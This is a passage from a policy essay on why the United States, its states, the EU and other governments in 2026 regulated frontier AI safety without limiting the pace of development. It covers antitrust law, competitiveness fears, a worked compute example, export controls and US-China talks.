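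The Trump administration has considerable influence over when companies release frontier models, although Congress has passed no law requiring approval. In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites developers to give national security agencies early access to their most cyber-capable models. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) notes that the order gives the government no authority to approve or block a launch.

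Officials completed a framework for these reviews in August but did not publish it, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) describes one exemption in it. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Protect Democracy has sued to obtain information about the framework. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), the White House had federal AI evaluators from an independent division of the Commerce Department report informally to a White House office.

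The demand for outside auditors has a similar basis. On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed an AI safety accord. On 3 December they agreed that each company would hire an external auditor by the end of the month. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) adds that they set January dates for control standards and board reviews. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls the accord "nonbinding".

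| Federal practice | Legal basis | Can it compel a company? |
|---|---|---|
| Early access to models | Executive Order 14409 | No |
| Review before release | Unpublished voluntary framework | No |
| Outside auditors | Accord of September 2026 | No |
| Export controls | Statute | Yes |

Export controls are the exception, and the threat of them may be why companies treat voluntary reviews as compulsory. Conner calls the result a "de facto" licensing system. A company could argue in court that no statute authorises it. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize steel mills during the Korean War because Congress hadn't given him that power. But a company that depends on the government for contracts and export permissions has good reasons not to sue.

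The administration obtained promises about auditors without waiting for Congress, so the lack of a statute didn't prevent it from also asking for a voluntary limit on pace, such as a 60-day wait. Such a limit would have been weak, because any company could have abandoned it without a penalty.

### Why companies can't simply agree to slow down

The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If rivals agreed to train smaller models or release them later, customers would get worse products than they would under competition. Courts count agreements to limit output among the most serious violations.

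Good intentions are rarely a good defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had banned competitive bidding among themselves, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether they were right, because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is good, and exceptions are up to Congress. The government has also objected to joint slowdowns in research. In 1969 it accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled.

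In September 2026 chatbot subscribers brought a suit of this kind against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies had coordinated to slow AI development and harmed paying customers, according to KGTV's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). The subscribers cite the public support of the companies' leaders for slowing down. They will need more evidence than this support, because plaintiffs must present facts that plausibly suggest an actual agreement, and rivals may say or do similar things independently. Anthropic's decision to delay its own training run is lawful if Anthropic made it alone.

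Even a weak suit can discourage companies from talking to each other about pacing. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver to allow safety talks, whereas Altman said safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Opponents of a waiver can reasonably worry that companies would use safety talks to discuss prices or keep out smaller rivals. Guidance carries less of that risk, but it wouldn't stop private plaintiffs like these subscribers from suing.

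Encouragement from the White House wouldn't protect the companies either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known of and approved their scheme to prop up petrol prices. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because they hadn't used the procedure Congress had provided. The Defense Production Act, however, lets the president approve voluntary agreements between companies and gives the companies a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. It might be able to stretch the Act to cover an agreement on AI, but it would have to connect the agreement to national defence, and companies could still leave.

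Companies can, however, legally lobby together for a law that slows all of them down. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled that railroads had not violated the Sherman Act by campaigning jointly for laws that would hurt truckers. Antitrust law therefore helps explain why the leading laboratories haven't agreed among themselves to slow down, but it doesn't stop a legislature from imposing a limit. It also gives companies that want a limit a reason to ask legislators for one.

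## Competitiveness fears as an explanation

Even if a limit on pace survives in court, it binds only companies within the adopting government's jurisdiction. Governments may have avoided such limits because they expected developers, investment or strategic advantage to go elsewhere. California and New York worry about losing companies to other states, the EU about falling further behind the United States, and the US federal government about losing to China.

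### Losing companies to another state

California has a lot to lose if AI developers leave. In 2024, more than half of global venture capital for AI startups went to companies in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). The state also had 15.7 percent of US job postings in AI, compared with 8.8 percent in Texas. It gets much of its income tax from a small number of very high earners, so the departure of one big developer could hurt its budget.

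Newsom only hinted at this fear in his veto message on SB 1047, but he had expressed it more openly before. At an AI event in San Francisco in May 2024, he warned that over-regulation could put California in a "perilous position". Twelve days before the veto, he told a technology conference that the bill could have a "chilling effect", particularly on open source developers.

When Newsom signed SB 53 a year later, his office's announcement included a section headed "California's AI dominance". He said the state could protect people while ensuring that "the growing AI industry continues to thrive". That claim is much easier to make about a law that mostly requires documents than about one that limits the pace of AI development.

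New York's politicians made a similar argument. IAPP reported Gounardes as saying that "tech innovation and safety don't have to be at odds", and according to Government Technology, Hochul praised the "unified benchmark" New York now shared with California. Matching another state's law is a sensible response to the fear of losing companies, because a company can't avoid the rules by moving from one state to the other. But matching also makes it harder for either state to regulate much more strictly than the other.

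These statements show that the fear was real and shaped how politicians designed and promoted their laws. But none shows a governor or sponsor rejecting a limit on pace for fear that companies would leave.

### Europe's fear of falling further behind

The best-known statement of Europe's competitiveness fears is *The future of European competitiveness*, a September 2024 report for the European Commission by Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister and president of the European Central Bank. Draghi found that American developers had built about 70 percent of foundation models since 2017. Close to 30 percent of the European startups founded between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion had moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States.

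Draghi put part of the blame on regulation. According to Lawfare, he counted about 100 EU technology laws and more than 270 regulators, and objected to rules that dictate business practices to prevent future risks. Speaking in person about the EU's privacy law and the AI Act, he said, "We are killing our companies", according to ANSA (2024). He also pointed to other causes, such as electricity, which can cost two to three times as much in Europe as in the United States, according to a Fortune (2026) article on his findings. Changing the AI Act would not close that price gap.

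Draghi's report can't explain the AI Act's original design, because the Act had entered into force a month earlier. Fears about competitiveness had already led France, Germany and Italy to try to keep binding duties off model developers in 2023. The report gave those fears more weight in later decisions. In February 2025 the Commission dropped a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. That September, Draghi called for a delay to the Act's rules on high-risk uses, and the Digital Omnibus delayed them in 2026.

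The safety duties for frontier models survived all this, perhaps because they fall mostly on American companies. For the same reason, fear of falling behind is a rather odd argument against a European limit on pace. A cap on the compute behind any model sold in the EU would constrain the American leaders first and might help Mistral catch up. A better reason for European governments to avoid a cap was that American developers might keep their best models out of Europe, leaving European businesses with weaker tools than their competitors.

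### Losing to China

The Trump administration has been the most explicit about competitiveness. Its July 2025 AI Action Plan treated winning the AI race as a national security and economic imperative and aimed for "global AI dominance" (quoted in DLA Piper's *White House unveils US AI Action Plan*, 2025). Trump has said that beating China matters most in the race (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

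Unlike the state politicians, federal officials have rejected slower development itself, citing China. This is the strongest documentary evidence for the competitiveness explanation, and it concerns the government with the best legal position to impose a limit. But by December 2026 Congress hadn't enacted a safety minimum for frontier models either, so fear of China helps explain why there is no federal limit on pace but explains less about why the governments that did legislate chose minimums and disclosure.

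### Two jurisdictions, two kinds of rule

An example shows why a government acting alone can adopt a safety minimum much more easily than a limit on pace. Jurisdiction A is home to the hypothetical developer planning fivefold growth, which trained its largest model this year with 3 × 10^26 FLOP. The developer has $10 billion in yearly revenue, and moving to jurisdiction B would cost it a one-time $1 billion. B has no rules and is home to a rival that is six months behind and whose training compute also grows fivefold a year. The rival's largest run this year therefore used about 1.3 × 10^26 FLOP.

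A's government can choose between two rules. The first is a safety minimum that requires about 50 specialists, each costing $1 million a year, including their computing. The second bars a developer from more than doubling the size of its largest training run each year.

| Rule in A | Developer's response | Its largest run in two years (FLOP) | World's largest run in two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
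| None | Stays | 7.5 × 10^27 | 7.5 × 10^27 |
| Safety minimum | Stays and complies | 7.5 × 10^27 | 7.5 × 10^27 |
| At most a doubling each year | Stays | 1.2 × 10^27 | 3.4 × 10^27, by the rival |
| At most a doubling each year | Moves to B | 7.5 × 10^27 | 7.5 × 10^27 |

The safety minimum costs the developer $50 million a year, or 0.5 percent of revenue. Moving would cost as much as 20 years of compliance, so the developer stays, and A gets a safer company at almost no economic cost.

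Under the doubling rule, the rival overtakes the developer within a year. After two years, the developer can use only about a third as much compute as the rival. If this gap costs the developer half its revenue, or $5 billion a year, moving to B pays for itself in less than three months. If the developer moves, A loses a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, and the world's largest training run is as big as it would have been anyway.

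Even if the developer can't move, the rule achieves little, because the rival reaches 7.5 × 10^27 FLOP six months after the developer would have. Acting alone, A can delay the frontier by at most the developer's lead over the best rival outside A's control. Epoch AI estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, so a limit that bound only American companies might delay the frontier by roughly that long.

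This assumes that the rival's speed doesn't depend on the developer's. If the rival improves mainly by copying the developer's methods or training on its output, slowing the developer also slows the rival, and the delay is longer. If engineers and investors leave A for B, the rival speeds up and the delay is shorter.

### Market access and scarce chips

The example also assumes that B's rival doesn't need anything from A. Suppose instead that $2.4 billion of the rival's $8 billion in revenue comes from sales in A, and that A lets companies sell there only if they follow its rule everywhere. The rival will spend $50 million to meet A's safety minimum rather than lose those sales. A law can spread this way without any other government enacting it, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the "Brussels effect". The United States Studies Centre expected California's SB 53 to have global repercussions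 for similar reasons.

The same threat works much less well for the doubling rule. If the rival expects slower growth to cost it half its revenue, or $4 billion a year, it would rather give up A's market. A would need allies whose markets, together with its own, account for more than half of the rival's sales. The cost of complying also falls as more of the rival's competitors comply, because fewer of them can get ahead of it. A large enough group of countries could therefore enforce a limit that none of its members could enforce alone.

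Control over chips would change the example more. If the rival can get the chips it needs only from A, A can slow both companies without B's consent, and the developer has much less reason to move. The United States comes close to this position because Nvidia is American and federal export rules cover many chips made abroad with American technology. The EU also has some leverage, because the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. California and New York, the two states that passed bans on releasing dangerous models, have no comparable control, so they were badly placed to go further and limit pace.

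### Did the enacted laws drive anybody away?

Opponents raised the same fears against the laws that passed. Critics of SB 53 warned that compliance could push AI development out of California (StateScoop) and that state laws could slow innovation while the United States was racing China (SiliconANGLE (2025)). KQED's *Newsom Signs California AI Transparency Bill Tailored to Meet Tech Industry Tastes* reported that the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, a business association, didn't want "undue burdens on the most innovative companies in the world". Newsom signed SB 53 anyway, so appeals to competitiveness weren't enough to stop a frontier AI law, though they may have stopped an expensive one.

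Good estimates of what these laws cost frontier developers are hard to find. In its 2021 proposal for the AI Act, the Commission estimated compliance costs of €6,000 to €7,000 for an average high-risk system worth €170,000, or about 4 percent. That estimate covers products such as recruitment software, and the rules for frontier models didn't exist yet. For a frontier developer, the cost relative to revenue depends mostly on the company's size. The team of 50 in the example would cost about 0.1 percent of revenue at a company with $40 billion, but 10 percent at one with $500 million. California, New York and Illinois impose their main duties only above $500 million in revenue, which spares the companies for which the cost would be proportionally highest. The largest developers also had safety teams before any law required them, so the laws add less to their costs than the full expense of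 such a team.

No frontier developer is known to have left California because of SB 53. Companies can leave, as Tesla, X and SpaceX did when Elon Musk moved their headquarters to Texas, but those moves had nothing to do with frontier AI laws. OpenAI asked California to toughen SB 53 in August 2026, which a company would be unlikely to do if the law were driving it out. Similarly, a 1995 review by Adam Jaffe and colleagues found little evidence that environmental regulation had a large effect on the competitiveness of American manufacturing, partly because complying was a small share of most companies' costs.

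Developers have withheld or delayed products in Europe. In 2024 Meta said it would not release its multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in Europe because of an "unpredictable" regulatory environment. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU about two months after its release in 180 other countries. Both cases mainly involved privacy law and happened before the AI Act's duties for models applied. They still support the fear that companies will withhold models from a market whose rules they find too burdensome, and a limit on pace would burden them far more than a privacy review.

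Illinois has no leading AI developer, so fear of losing companies can't explain why it didn't propose a limit on the pace of AI development. Its legislators could still have thought a limit would be pointless because the state had no leading developer to slow down.

### Export controls as a limit on another country's pace

Since 2022 the United States has limited the growth of training compute in China but not at home. That October the Biden administration banned exports of the most advanced AI chips to China without a licence. A few weeks earlier its national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies. The policy restricts China's access to chips in order to affect its pace relative to the United States.

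In January 2025 the Biden administration went further and published a rule that would have limited most countries to the equivalent of about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips each through 2027, with exceptions for close allies and approved companies. At 40 percent of their rated speed, 50,000 H100s could complete a training run of about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, about a third the size of Grok 4's. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

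The Trump administration later tightened controls of its own. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres that provide "significant" compute to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also adds licence requirements for five countries, including Malaysia and Singapore, because chips sold there may end up elsewhere. It is meant to stop companies from using remote computing to get around existing restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026).

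Federal officials therefore knew how to write a limit on compute, had agencies to run it and believed that it would slow AI development, but they lacked a reason to apply one to their own companies. A domestic cap would be harder to enforce than a limit on chip shipments, because officials can check a shipment more easily than they can check what a company does with chips it already owns. But the remote access rule tries to regulate how data centres use their chips, which is closer to what a domestic cap would require.

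The controls also show how a limit on inputs loses its effect over time. Bessent said the H200, Nvidia's second-tier chip, was the best one China could buy with a licence, but that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to develop their own. He thought they were "probably many years behind". If he is right, the United States has more room to slow down than talk of a race suggests. Lifland estimated that a 60- to 90-day wait would cause a delay of about two months, less than a third of the seven-month lead that Epoch AI measured. Export controls could allow the United States to adopt a modest domestic limit and keep its lead, although the administration has used them to protect a fast pace at home.

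### Talks and declarations in 2026

If governments avoided limits mainly because they feared acting alone, talks between them should have been the place to propose a common limit. Trump and Xi met several times in 2026. *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026) reports that they had signed nothing on AI after their May meeting in Beijing. In September they agreed in Washington to hold a regular dialogue on AI and open a communication channel for AI incidents. Berkowitz notes that nobody had made clear which incidents would justify using the channel.

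They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the new chip rule took effect. Trump opposed global rules that he said could constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Such an agreement would restrict how armed forces use AI, but not how fast companies develop it.

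Ten days earlier, six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories included France, Canada, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not the United States or China. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

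Britain wants to go further when it chairs the G20 in 2027. Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned on 30 November that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, and called for a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails (Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026)). Under these guardrails, humans should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should disclose risks and report incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, and AI should serve the public good. None of the four would limit the pace of the self-improvement he warned about.

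Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek an international agreement before introducing its own AI law. A government afraid of acting alone would behave this way. But even proposals for joint action by many countries repeated the tests, reports and outside checks already in national laws. This counts against the idea that governments wanted to limit pace and only lacked partners. Governments may have left out limits because they expected the United States to refuse, or because they too preferred to regulate safety without slowing progress.

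The US and China would also struggle to agree on the form of a common limit. While export controls restricted its chips, China would have little reason to accept a limit that doubled every year, because it would preserve the American lead. A fixed cap would let China catch up, which American officials have spent four years trying to prevent. Brookings lists the link between the new dialogue and chip controls among the issues the two governments have yet to settle. The two governments also have little experience discussing AI with each other. When they met in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans sent technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials.
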